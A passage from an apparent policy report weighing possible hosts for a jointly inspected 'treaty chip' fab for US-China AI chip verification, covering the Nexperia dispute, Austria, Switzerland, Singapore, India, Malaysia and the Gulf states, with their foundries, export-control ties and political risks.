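On 2 November, judges in the two countries issued conflicting orders. The Dongguan court made an order that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling patents or other assets. A court in The Hague barred Nexperia China from using a Chinese judgment inside the EU to limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights. Nexperia also began a claim for $2 billion in damages, Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported. It accuses Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese subsidiaries of building a competing supply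 chain. Wingtech rejected the allegations as one-sided and said the court had not yet formally registered the case, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber found that Wingtech had undermined the court's earlier decisions and ordered the company to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. It also barred Wingtech from interfering with Nexperia's business or using the Chinese court's new order to block a long-term solution. Fines could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

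Wingtech says the court-appointed officials proposed a solution in which it would keep Nexperia's Chinese companies and outside investors would buy control of the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. They also argue that returning control to Wingtech could endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries.

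Wingtech will appeal. It says the ruling has no legal effect in China, and that anyone who helps break the Chinese court's orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). A manager with duties in both countries could therefore break the law in one country by obeying a court in the other.

### What Nexperia means for a treaty chip

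Both powers would have agreed to a treaty chip fab beforehand, but the Nexperia dispute suggests that a Chinese shareholding would not protect China's interests in a European plant. The Dutch took control of Nexperia away from its Chinese owner, Wingtech, without taking its property. To give China a dependable say, the agreement would have to limit the host country's emergency powers and its courts' authority over the fab.

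The packaging plant should also be outside both powers' reach, unlike Nexperia's in Dongguan, China. GlobalFoundries has arranged to send some of its Dresden wafers to a plant in Porto for packaging. This keeps them in Europe, but the plant belongs to the American company Amkor, so a treaty chip fab would do better to package its own chips.

Europe still has the right processes in volume and many engineers who have built security chips. It also continues to receive public money, including €659 million in German aid for four more chip plants, which the EU approved in July 2026 (Reuters' *EU approves €659 million in German aid for four chip plants*). Its courts publish reasons and hear appeals, and the Enterprise Chamber kept its measures in place after the minister had backed down. American officials would probably find all this reassuring, but Chinese officials may not, because they have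 watched the same court rule against a Chinese owner for more than a year.

The alliance with the United States is the bigger obstacle. A German government might refuse an American request to stop deliveries to China, but it relies on American troops and intelligence. China has leverage too, since European carmakers could not manage for two months without Chinese-packaged chips. China would probably not trust a Dresden fab to make the third chip, which would decide the result when the chips from the two blocs disagreed.

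### Switzerland and Austria

Neither country belongs to NATO. In January 2025 the Biden administration also left both off a list of 18 allies and partners that could buy American AI chips without limits, though the Trump administration dropped the policy that May. China might find their distance from the United States reassuring.

Austria has a larger chip industry. The fab at Premstätten, near Graz, could probably make a simple signing chip at 180 nm. Villach has a large, modern fab with skilled staff, but it belongs to a German company and makes the wrong sort of chip. A guarantee processor would need a new production line.

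Austria's neutrality is also mainly military. As an EU member, it applies EU sanctions and export rules, and it has screened foreign investment under its own law since 2020. It could promise to keep deliveries going, but if an EU measure conflicted with that promise, other EU governments would have to agree to exempt the fab. But Austria has long hosted international organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency.

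Switzerland is outside the EU and can write its own export rules. It has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014. Its first general investment screening law, which parliament passed in December 2025, covers only buyers controlled by foreign states. But Switzerland is still easy to pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and three months later it agreed to cut the tariff to 15% after Swiss companies promised large investments in the United States. Switzerland also has very little chip production, so a treaty chip fab there would start almost from nothing.

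Ireland is neutral too and has a much more advanced fab, at Leixlip near Dublin. But that fab belongs to Intel, and the American government bought about a tenth of Intel in August 2025.

A neutral country could do part of the work much sooner than all of it. A fab in Dresden could make the wafers, and staff at a plant in Austria or Switzerland could test and package the chips and supervise the creation of their keys. Inspectors from both powers could then watch the stages where a single dishonest employee might do the most harm, without entering the German fab, which also makes military chips. The neutral plant would still depend on Germany for wafers, so it would need a large stock of them before either government relied on it.

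## Could Singapore host production?

Unlike Switzerland and Austria, Singapore has several large foundries that could make a treaty chip. It also has no formal alliance with the United States or China. But foreign companies own all of those foundries. In late 2026, Singapore's government was also negotiating a way for American officials to enforce American export controls there, which Chinese negotiators would certainly notice.

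### Four foundries and their owners

Chipmaking provides roughly 6% of Singapore's economic output, and officials often say that about one in ten of the world's chips comes from the country. Some of the biggest plants belong to Micron, an American company that makes only its own memory chips. Four others are foundries or mainly make chips their owners designed. Figures other than those for VSMC are approximate.

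| Fab | Process | Yearly capacity | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, Woodlands | Down to 40 nm | 1.5 million wafers | Mubadala of Abu Dhabi holds most shares; American headquarters |
| UMC, Pasir Ris | Down to 22 nm | More than 1 million wafers after its latest expansion | Public shareholders; Taiwanese headquarters |
| VSMC, Tampines | 130 to 40 nm | 528,000 wafers by 2029 | Vanguard (Taiwan) 60%, NXP (Netherlands) 40% |
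| SSMC, Pasir Ris | 250 to 140 nm | 600,000 smaller wafers | NXP 61%, TSMC 39% |

UMC's plant best suits a guarantee processor because it runs the newest process of the four. Any of the four plants could make a simpler signing chip.

VSMC opened a $7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore in September 2026. The fab's first sample lot had a yield above 99%, and volume production should start in early 2027, according to *VSMC opens US$7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore* (Oh, 2026). Construction took only 22 months. TSMC helped by sending staff, licensing key technology to Vanguard and placing orders, the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *世界先進大擴產／世界先進星國12吋廠22個月啟用 台積電DNA助脫胎換骨*. A new treaty chip fab could not count on being built that fast without a similar partner.

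Customers have already booked all of VSMC's capacity, and the owners are considering a second fab (Chen 2026, *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2*). A treaty order would need little of that capacity, because at full output the plant could make the roughly 410 wafers for a million treaty chips in about seven hours. The difficulty is persuading the managers to let two rival governments inspect their production line for an order worth about $1 million, at around $2,500 a wafer. Governments would therefore probably have to pay far more than the market price.

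The owners are a bigger problem for China. GlobalFoundries also runs the Dresden plant and has Pentagon contracts to protect. VSMC and SSMC both depend on TSMC, which licenses technology to VSMC and is a shareholder in SSMC. Singapore had wanted TSMC itself to build a fab there, but TSMC chose not to commit to one, according to Ho (2026) in *Exclusive Interview*.

UMC has fabs in China as well as Taiwan, so it has more reason than most chipmakers to stay on good terms with Beijing. But it was also the partner of Fujian Jinhua, the memory maker that lost its American suppliers in 2018. In October 2020, UMC pleaded guilty in an American court to trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. It would be very unlikely to defy the US government over a $1 million order.

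Singapore once had a large foundry of its own, Chartered Semiconductor. The state investment company Temasek owned most of Chartered until 2009, when it agreed to sell its stake to an Abu Dhabi fund. Chartered's plants are now GlobalFoundries' Singapore operation.

### Close to both, allied with neither

Scholars often describe Singapore's foreign policy as hedging, which means keeping good relations with rival powers without committing to either. The political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee, who has compared Singapore's approach with Malaysia's, stresses that a hedging state deliberately adopts policies that work against each other, so that it will not be ruined if it has misjudged which power will prevail.

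Singapore's military ties are mostly with the United States. American ships and aircraft have used its bases under a 1990 agreement that now runs to 2035. Its pilots train in Arizona and Idaho, and Singapore's air force has ordered American F-35 fighters. But Singapore turned down major non-NATO ally status when the United States offered it in 2003.

Singapore's economic ties are more balanced. China has been its largest partner for trade in goods since 2013, and Singaporean companies are among the biggest foreign investors in China. American companies are the biggest foreign investors in Singapore.

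Ministers say that Singapore does not take sides and acts on its own interests and principles, mainly respect for international law and the right of small states not to be invaded. Swiss neutrality, by contrast, includes a legal duty to stay out of other countries' wars. Singapore promises only to judge each dispute for itself, so the two powers would find it harder to predict what it would do with a fab in a crisis.

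### Russia and the armoured vehicles

That judgment led Singapore to impose sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 it banned exports of military goods to Russia, along with many electronics, computers and telecommunications products, and restricted dealings with four Russian banks. It was the only government in Southeast Asia to impose sanctions of its own. The UN Security Council had not authorised sanctions, because Russia had a veto, and Singapore had rarely imposed them without the council's approval. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, argued that a small country could not accept a larger country invading a smaller neighbour.

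Chinese officials would ask whether Singapore would do the same after an attack on Taiwan. Singapore might not see the two cases as equivalent, since it has a one-China policy and does not recognise Taiwan as a state. It has not said what it would do, and probably never will. An agreement on treaty chips would therefore have to exempt them from Singapore's national sanctions. It should also exempt them from ordinary export permit requirements, because Singapore's list of strategic goods includes some encryption products.

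China has also put pressure on Singapore. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles returning from an exercise in Taiwan. China's foreign ministry used the seizure to object to Singapore's military contacts with Taiwan. Hong Kong released the vehicles after about two months. Singapore did not publicly give up its training in Taiwan, but the seizure showed how easily one of the powers can hold cargo as leverage when it passes through a port that power controls. Treaty chips would have to travel by routes that avoid such ports.

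### The servers that went to Malaysia

The cases over Nvidia chips are better evidence of how Singapore might treat a fab. In February 2025, police charged three men over servers from American suppliers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The investigation had begun with an anonymous tip, and by mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The latest charges alone concern 917 servers.

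Prosecutors say three executives of the Aperia group of companies lied to the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Police froze a house worth S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, as Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case*.

The alleged offence is fraud by false representation, which means deceiving the seller. None of these people is accused of breaking American export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (November 2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but expects companies to take them into account and will punish anyone who gets around them dishonestly.

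A treaty chip fab that openly supplied a Chinese buyer against American wishes would therefore not seem to commit this offence. This is a legal advantage, because an American ban would not automatically become a Singaporean one. But BIS could still cut off the fab's supply of machines and software, and Singapore's government, which "expects" companies to consider foreign controls, might do little to help a fab that ignored them.

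### Megaspeed

The ministry's statement mostly concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that some of the chips reached Chinese users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025 but says it learned of the American interest only on 24 June, when BIS officials came to inspect Megaspeed's goods and records with the company's consent. Singaporean police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, the same day and impounded her passport.

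The police needed records from outside Singapore to find out where the servers had ended up. They asked American authorities several times for help getting information from Super Micro, but the Ministry of Home Affairs says they received little. In February 2026 the police decided they did not have enough evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. They warned her for giving them inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Investigations of the company and six other people continue.

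Some commentators accused Singapore of letting Huang go. Chee Wee Kiong replied in The Straits Times' *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026) that the authorities could not hold someone indefinitely just because a case had attracted international attention. Chee also argued that Singapore was not to blame for failing to prove facts when others had not supplied the evidence. The opinion piece defends the government throughout, but the outcome supports part of it. American intelligence suspected Huang of working for China, which Beijing denies, and Singapore still released her when its own police could not make a case. Chinese officials might take some comfort from that.

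The case also shows that a host country can struggle to track the goods that pass through it. Although Singapore is a close partner of the United States, it could not get the records it wanted from an American company. If one of the two powers accused the fab of diverting treaty chips, investigators would need delivery records from data centres in both countries, so the agreement would have to require both governments to hand them over.

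### "We do not enforce America's export controls"

The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 applies to Singapore even though Singapore had joined Pax Silica. BIS announced the rule the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.

Singapore did not protest, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the government could help American officials check how companies in Singapore used the chips (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Wong also played down the economic damage. Customers with Singapore billing addresses provided 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 figures, but only about 1% of the chips were used in the country, and most of the rest never entered it.

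The government's main aim was to keep buying chips. In *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, Ng (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, spoke of "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and said there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington. The United States could therefore put pressure on Singapore without cutting off the fab's own supplies, by threatening to refuse licences for Singapore's data centres until the government stopped a delivery of treaty chips to China.

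On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Within hours Singapore's prime minister told reporters in Canberra, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that Singapore was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports that the two governments were also discussing how to share information.

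It is hard to say how much of a problem this mechanism would be. If it only lets BIS officials visit companies that have bought American AI chips, it need not affect a treaty chip fab. It might be useful practice, because a fab would have to admit foreign inspectors anyway. But China would want equal rights at the fab, and a guarantee that the United States would not use information its officials collected elsewhere in Singapore to identify the fab's staff or suppliers.

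### How the two capitals and the public see it

US officials have described Singapore in somewhat conflicting ways. In the same week that BIS labelled the country a diversion risk, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler met Teo, and the two acknowledged a strong record of cooperation, according to Tham. American officials seem to trust Singapore's government more than they trust the companies registered there.

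China's tone toward Singapore has changed. In 2016 its state-run newspaper *Global Times* accused Singapore of taking America's side over the South China Sea. In 2023 the two governments upgraded their relationship to an "all-round high-quality future-oriented partnership". When the American rule came out in November 2026, Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) relayed the Singaporean ministries' statement, and Beijing criticized only Washington.

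Opinion inside Singapore is divided too. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singaporean research centre, regularly asks officials, academics and business people across Southeast Asia which power the region should join if it had to choose. In 2024 about six in ten of those from Singapore chose the United States. The general public may see things differently. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, about two thirds of Singaporeans viewed China favourably and about half viewed the United States favourably. The questions differed, so the figures do not measure a gap precisely, but they suggest that a Singaporean government would meet resistance at home whichever side it favoured.

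Companies may find the balance harder to keep than the government does. Greg Poling of the Washington think tank CSIS expects the choice between American and Chinese technology to become "progressively harder" until companies are "forced to make a decision", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The article notes that the November rule does not itself make companies leave the Chinese market.

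### A good venue on a small island

Singapore has tens of thousands of experienced chip workers. Toolmakers such as Applied Materials build machines there, so engineers and some spare parts would be nearby. The machines would still fall under American export controls, because American companies design them.

Singapore's courts have a good reputation, and Chinese and American companies regularly settle commercial disputes at its arbitration centre. China and the United States both signed the UN convention on mediated settlements there in 2019. Singapore also hosted the 2018 meeting between Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, and in 2025 it brought together AI researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. Both governments would therefore be dealing with a familiar place, though this doesn't prove that either would obey an arbitrator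 over treaty chips.

Singapore also hosts the secretariat of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, whose members include the United States, China and Taiwan. Singaporean law already provides for granting immunities to international organizations, but a chip factory would need much broader immunities than an office does.

Singapore's main physical weakness is its size. It covers less than 750 square kilometres, gets nearly all its electricity from imported natural gas, and buys much of its water from Malaysia, though its fabs use a lot of recycled water. A blockade or a war in the surrounding seas could stop deliveries even if nobody attacked the plant. Keeping a second stock of finished chips in another country would be a sensible precaution.

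### Who should own a Singapore fab

Buying from UMC would be quickest and might be good enough for prototypes. But for regular supply, China would be relying on a Taiwanese company that has already paid an American fine.

A company owned by the Singaporean state would have no Pentagon contracts to lose and no foreign shareholders to please. The state has owned a foundry before, through Temasek's stake in Chartered. But every demand from Washington or Beijing would go straight to a government that needs American AI chips and Chinese trade. A 2024 investment law also lets Singapore take control of companies it has designated as critical to national security. After Nexperia, Chinese negotiators would want the fab exempt from that law.

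An international organization would be the most acceptable owner, with equal rights for the United States and China and with Singapore as host. A state company could provide the site and staff under contract. If either country asked Singapore to withhold a shipment, ministers could reply that they had no authority to do so, much as Swiss ministers did over arms re-exports.

That ownership would make Singapore a more credible source than Dresden for the tie-breaking third chip. China would still want to see the terms of the American enforcement mechanism before agreeing.

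## Could India, Malaysia or a Gulf state host production?

Malaysia could probably make a simple signing chip within two years. India may be able to make a guarantee processor by about 2030, but China has strong reasons to refuse an Indian site. The Gulf states could pay for a fab more easily than either country, but they have none now, and Iran attacked several Gulf states in 2026.

### Dholera: $11 billion and no wafers yet

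Indian engineers design chips for companies around the world, but India manufactures very few. The government had approved 12 chip plants by July 2026, and nine of them will only package chips, according to IMPRI's *India Semiconductor Mission 2.0 (2026)* (2026). Only packaging has started so far. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened two more packaging plants in September, Kumar (2026) reports in *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units*.

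Only one of the 12 will make ordinary silicon chips. Tata Electronics is building it at Dholera, Gujarat, for about $11 billion, and the government agreed to pay up to half, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to Start India's First Chip Fab with 90nm Technology*. The Taiwanese foundry PSMC is providing 110 to 28 nm processes and training for a fee, but owns no share of the fab. ASML (2026) has signed a memorandum of understanding to supply lithography machines.

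At the ground-breaking for Tata's Dholera fab in March 2024, technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a first chip in December 2026 (The Pioneer's *First chip from Tata's Dholera plant will be out in December 2026* (2024)). By July 2026 he was expecting commercial production in mid-2028. Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026) also puts the first wafer in 2028. On 3 December 2026 the fab was still "in advanced stages of construction", according to Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). If Tata meets the new date, production will start more than four years after ground-breaking, whereas VSMC built and opened its Singapore fab in 22 months.

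Dholera will also start with older processes. TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that early production would rely mainly on 90 nm. Tata replied that it had always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later. PSMC said that technology transfers usually go in that order, which is sensible for an inexperienced workforce. A signing chip could use the 90 nm line from the start, but a guarantee processor probably couldn't be made there until 40 or 28 nm is available, perhaps in 2029 or 2030.

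Staffing may be harder than construction. *India Notifies First Chip Fabrication Plant at Dholera SEZ* (Shiraguppi, 2026) reports that the special economic zone around the Dholera fab should eventually employ 21,000 people. Very few people in India have run a fab, so Tata has sent engineers to PSMC in Taiwan for training. Two Japanese companies, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical, will supply some of the chemicals.

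### The state-owned fab at Mohali

India has one working silicon fab, the government's Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali, Punjab. It makes 180 nm chips, mostly for space, defence and medical equipment. Israel's Tower Semiconductor is its technology partner and helps run the line, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid*. The lab could in principle make a signing chip.

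India's Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) in Mohali has a poor record. A fire wrecked the plant in 1989. Tewari, in *Regarding need for financial audit and modernization of Semi Conductor Laboratory*, a statement to the Indian parliament, complains of decades of losses, obsolete technology and repeated delays to the laboratory's upgrade. The government is now spending about $505 million on an upgrade, and Digital India's *Government of India to invest ₹4,500 crore for modernization of SCL Mohali* reports its promise not to privatise the laboratory. Digital Terminal's *Government Confirms ₹4,500 Crore Investment to Upgrade Mohali Semiconductor Lab* gives the target as 100 times the present wafer output, which suggests that the present output is tiny.

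Analysts disagree about whether a government can run a fab well. In DIGITIMES's *India's state-run chip fab upgrade puts public-sector model to the test*, the consultant Danish Faruqui says a state fab could give India an assured supply that countries relying on private foundries lack. Manish Rawat of the research firm TechInsights says government fabs elsewhere have struggled to reach commercial yields because they are slow to correct drift in the manufacturing process. India's procurement rules could also delay repairs. An internationally owned fab could have the same problems, especially if two rival governments had to approve each purchase.

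The lowest bidders for the upgrade were Tata, the Indian chip company Cyient and the American toolmaker Applied Materials (*Tata, Cyient and Applied Materials units shortlisted as L1 bidders*). Applied's part appears to be the production-control software, which controls how each machine treats each batch of wafers and records what was done. Inspectors looking for a swapped mask would depend on those records, so Chinese inspectors would object to American software keeping those records. Indian officials are also unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into the plant, because it makes chips for India's armed forces.

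### Would Beijing accept an Indian site?

India has acted as a neutral party between the United States and China before. When the Korean War ended in 1953, the two sides could not agree on what to do with more than 22,000 prisoners who refused to go home. Both accepted India as chair of the commission that took charge of them, and Indian soldiers guarded the camps. India was then a leading advocate of non-alignment, the policy of joining neither Cold War bloc.

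In 1962 China defeated India in a border war, and India asked the United States for weapons. The two countries still have not settled the border, and a fight in the Galwan valley in June 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. Two months earlier India had begun requiring government approval for all investment from neighbouring countries, and after the fight it banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. It also issued few visas to Chinese technicians, even when Indian factories needed them to install machines. Similar restrictions could obstruct a treaty chip fab, which would need Chinese inspectors on site for decades.

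Relations between India and China improved after they agreed on border patrols in October 2024, and Modi visited China in August 2025. But China had used its own leverage that year by slowing exports of rare earth magnets to India. Hundreds of Chinese engineers also left the iPhone factories that the Taiwanese company Foxconn runs in India.

Chinese officials could object to Dholera in particular because its processes come from Taiwan's PSMC and India has signed both the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations. Tata is also preparing to make transistors there for Nexperia, according to Webindia123, and Beijing may see that as helping the Dutch side of the company replace its Chinese factories. In Dholera's favour, PSMC also helped found Nexchip, a foundry in Hefei, China, in 2015, so Chinese engineers know PSMC's methods and could probably inspect a related process competently.

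Washington would have fewer objections to India, mostly about Russia. In October 2024 it sanctioned 19 Indian companies, accusing them of supplying Russia's war effort. In August 2025 President Trump added a 25% tariff on Indian goods to make India stop buying Russian oil. He removed it in February 2026, saying India had agreed to stop. India had held out for about six months, roughly as long as Sweden did in 1950–51.

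India would also have to protect the site from Pakistan, which buys most of its imported weapons from China. During four days of fighting in May 2025, air-raid sirens sounded around Mohali, and Pakistani drones reached Gujarat, where Dholera is a few hundred kilometres from the Pakistani border.

China might find India easier to accept as an inspector. In September 2026 the Indian company HCLTech opened a laboratory in Bengaluru for testing chips and analyzing why they fail, according to The Pioneer's *HCLTech launches Rs 185-crore semiconductor laboratory in Bengaluru* (2026). That analysis uses many of the skills needed to photograph a sampled treaty chip. If laboratories in several countries shared the inspection work, China wouldn't have to rely on the Indian results alone.

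### Malaysia's plants

Malaysia has much more experience. Intel opened a plant in Penang in 1972, and the country now has about 13% of the world market for assembling, testing and packaging chips, according to MIDA, the government's investment agency. It has fewer fabs, and all those in operation use old processes or make power chips. The process ranges below are approximate.

| Fab | Process | Owner | Possible treaty chip |
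|---|---|---|---|
| SilTerra, Kulim | 180 to 110 nm | DNeX (Malaysia) 60%, a Beijing fund 40% | Signing chip |
| X-FAB, Kuching | 350 to 130 nm | X-FAB (Belgian holding company and others) | Signing chip |
| Infineon, Kulim | Power chips | Infineon (Germany) | None |
| CHIPX, site not announced | Gallium nitride and silicon carbide | CHIPX | None; only a plan |

The CHIPX plant described by I-Connect007 would use materials meant for power and optical chips, so it would not help make verification chips even if the company built it. Malaysia wants to train 60,000 highly skilled engineers by 2030, according to the industry association SEMI. If enough of them learn to run fabs, the country could staff a newer production line.

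A packaging plant in Penang has had American and Chinese owners for ten years. In 2016 the Chinese company Tongfu bought 85% of it from AMD, an American designer of processors and AI chips, and AMD kept the rest. The companies have kept working together while their governments tightened export controls on each other. They share a commercial interest that two governments checking on each other would lack, but the plant shows that Malaysia can host such a partnership without either government forcing it to close.

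### SilTerra and its shareholders

Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, Khazanah, owned the foundry SilTerra until July 2021, when the technology group DNeX bought 60% for 168.3 million ringgit and a chip investment fund with links to the Chinese state took the rest (The Star's *DNeX completes buying 60% stake in Silterra* (2021)). The whole foundry cost 273 million ringgit, or about $65 million, according to the fund's law firm, Rahmat Lim & Partners (2021). The buyers promised at least 200 million ringgit of new capital.

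The Dholera fab will cost well over 100 times as much. Two governments that needed only a signing chip could buy an old, loss-making fab for less than the price of a single advanced lithography machine. They would get machines, a trained workforce and a working process.

SilTerra still loses money. DNeX's *Dagang NeXchange Berhad Annual Report 2025* lists 2025 sales of 639.1 million ringgit (about $150 million) for its chip business and a loss of 104.6 million ringgit before tax and impairments. A treaty order at ordinary prices would not fix that, because a million signing chips measuring 2 by 2 millimetres would fill only about 150 wafers, worth perhaps $100,000. But managers who are short of money might welcome a government contract that paid for a guarded production line, which a busy foundry would refuse.

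The company's ownership is also in dispute. SilTerra and DNeX's chip unit are in arbitration with TTCL over the shareholders' agreement of July 2021. In another case, the investor MIMAS says its agreements to become a shareholder are valid. DNeX argues that those agreements needed prior approval, apparently from Malaysia's trade ministry, and that proceeding without it would put SilTerra's operating licence at risk. The ministry may therefore be able to use the licence to stop the fab from operating. Any host agreement would have to remove that power.

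China should have few objections to SilTerra, because the fund owns 40% of it and the foundry has agreed to supply $400 million of wafers over several years to ChipOne, a Beijing chip designer (The Sun's *SilTerra in US$400 million deal to supply wafers to China's ChipOne*). American officials would ask what the fund's representatives can see and whom they can appoint. If BIS put the fund on the Entity List, the 50% rule would not automatically extend to SilTerra, because the fund owns less than half of it. But BIS advises exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign, so American toolmakers might hesitate to service the plant.

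SilTerra licensed its first processes from the American company LSI Logic and developed later ones with imec. Its machines are already running, so it depends on American and Japanese suppliers mainly for spare parts.

### Malaysia's permits for American AI chips

Malaysia has no military alliance with either power. In 1971 the founding members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, declared in Kuala Lumpur that they wanted the region to become a zone of peace and neutrality. China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner since 2009, although Chinese coastguard ships regularly patrol near Malaysian gas fields in the South China Sea. In October 2025 American and Chinese negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur to prepare the trade truce.

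In July 2025, about ten days after reports that Washington planned to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia, the country's trade ministry introduced its own controls. Exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, now requires a permit and at least 30 days' notice to the government. Unlike Singapore, Malaysia added a rule for American chips to its own export controls, but the United States still included Malaysia in the November 2026 licensing rule.

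A treaty chip made at SilTerra would not need the permit, because it is neither American nor an AI chip. A finished FlexHEG device would need one if a Malaysian plant had joined the treaty chip to an Nvidia processor. The simplest solution is to export the treaty chips on their own and let each country attach them to its AI chips.

A trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 is a bigger worry for China. Malaysia promised to cooperate on American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them, and China's commerce ministry said it had grave concerns. The deal has been in doubt since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to sign it. If the deal survives, the host agreement would have to say that treaty chips are exempt, so that Malaysia doesn't make conflicting promises to Washington and Beijing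 about the same shipment.

### Money without a fab in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi's state fund has owned most of GlobalFoundries, a large foundry, since 2009, but none of the company's fabs are in Abu Dhabi. Soon after the takeover, the owners announced a fab there that would open in about 2015, but they never built it. In 2024 and 2025, American newspapers reported that TSMC and Samsung had discussed huge plants in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but neither company has committed to one. Owning GlobalFoundries also hasn't given Abu Dhabi much say over who gets its chips, because the company still follows American export rules.

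Saudi Arabia's plans are mostly for chip design. In 2024 it launched a programme to attract 50 design companies by 2030, and its sovereign wealth fund set up a manufacturing company, Alat, with $100 billion to invest in electronics and other industries. Alat has not built a chip fab. Either country would have to import nearly all the staff and machines, though both have cheap energy and can desalinate enough water.

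The Gulf states' dealings over AI chips suggest they might yield to American pressure. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology firms. American legislators wanted the Commerce Department to investigate it, and by early 2024 G42 was removing the equipment and had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security terms that both governments backed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

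In May 2024, Alat's chief executive told Bloomberg that the company would sell its Chinese holdings if the US government asked. A government whose companies would comply with such requests would find it hard to refuse an American request to withhold treaty chips, because it wants many more AI chips and depends on American forces for its defence.

G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers when it had to choose, despite China's influence in the Gulf. China is the biggest buyer of the Gulf's oil, Huawei built much of the region's mobile network equipment, and in 2023 Chinese diplomats brokered a deal to restore relations between Saudi Arabia and Iran.

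The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 makes a Gulf site much less attractive. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and within days drones had damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. A fab cannot move its work to another country as a data centre's customers often can, and even a short power cut can ruin wafers that have been in production for two months. China would also object to American forces defending the fab.

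The war also affected fabs far from the fighting, because Iranian attacks halted helium production in Qatar. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. A treaty chip fab should hold a helium reserve wherever it is built.

### Two years or ten

| | India | Malaysia | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working fab | Mohali, 180 nm; Dholera due in 2028 | SilTerra and X-FAB, 110 nm and older | None |
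| Staff | Many designers, few fab workers | Experienced in packaging and older processes | Nearly all from abroad |
| Tools | New, from Western and Japanese suppliers | Older and already installed | None |
| Ties to Washington | Pax Silica member; disputes over Russia | Own permits for American AI chips | American bases; AI chips under conditions |
| Ties to Beijing | Border conflict; limits on Chinese investment | Largest trading partner; 40% of SilTerra | Oil sales; Huawei networks |
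| Physical security | Some risk from Pakistan | Good; depends on open sea and air routes | Attacked in 2026 |

To deliver within two years, a host would need a production line that is already running. SilTerra or X-FAB could make a signing chip, and a plant in Penang could package it and supervise the creation of keys. The designers would still have to adapt the layout to the foundry's process and test a first batch, which could take most of that time. In India, the Mohali fab would be in the middle of its upgrade, and the Dholera fab would at best have produced its first wafers.

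Over ten years, a country could finish a fab or build a newer one, so its political relations would matter more than the machines it has today. Malaysia would need a 40 or 28 nm line for guarantee processors and a clear exemption from its promises to Washington. India should have the process and a large workforce by then, but it would need a lasting improvement in its relations with China. The Gulf states would need ten years without another war just to make foreign engineers willing to settle there. They could be more useful by helping to pay for a fab in Malaysia, as long as this did not give them a vote on deliveries.

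## What do the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf show?

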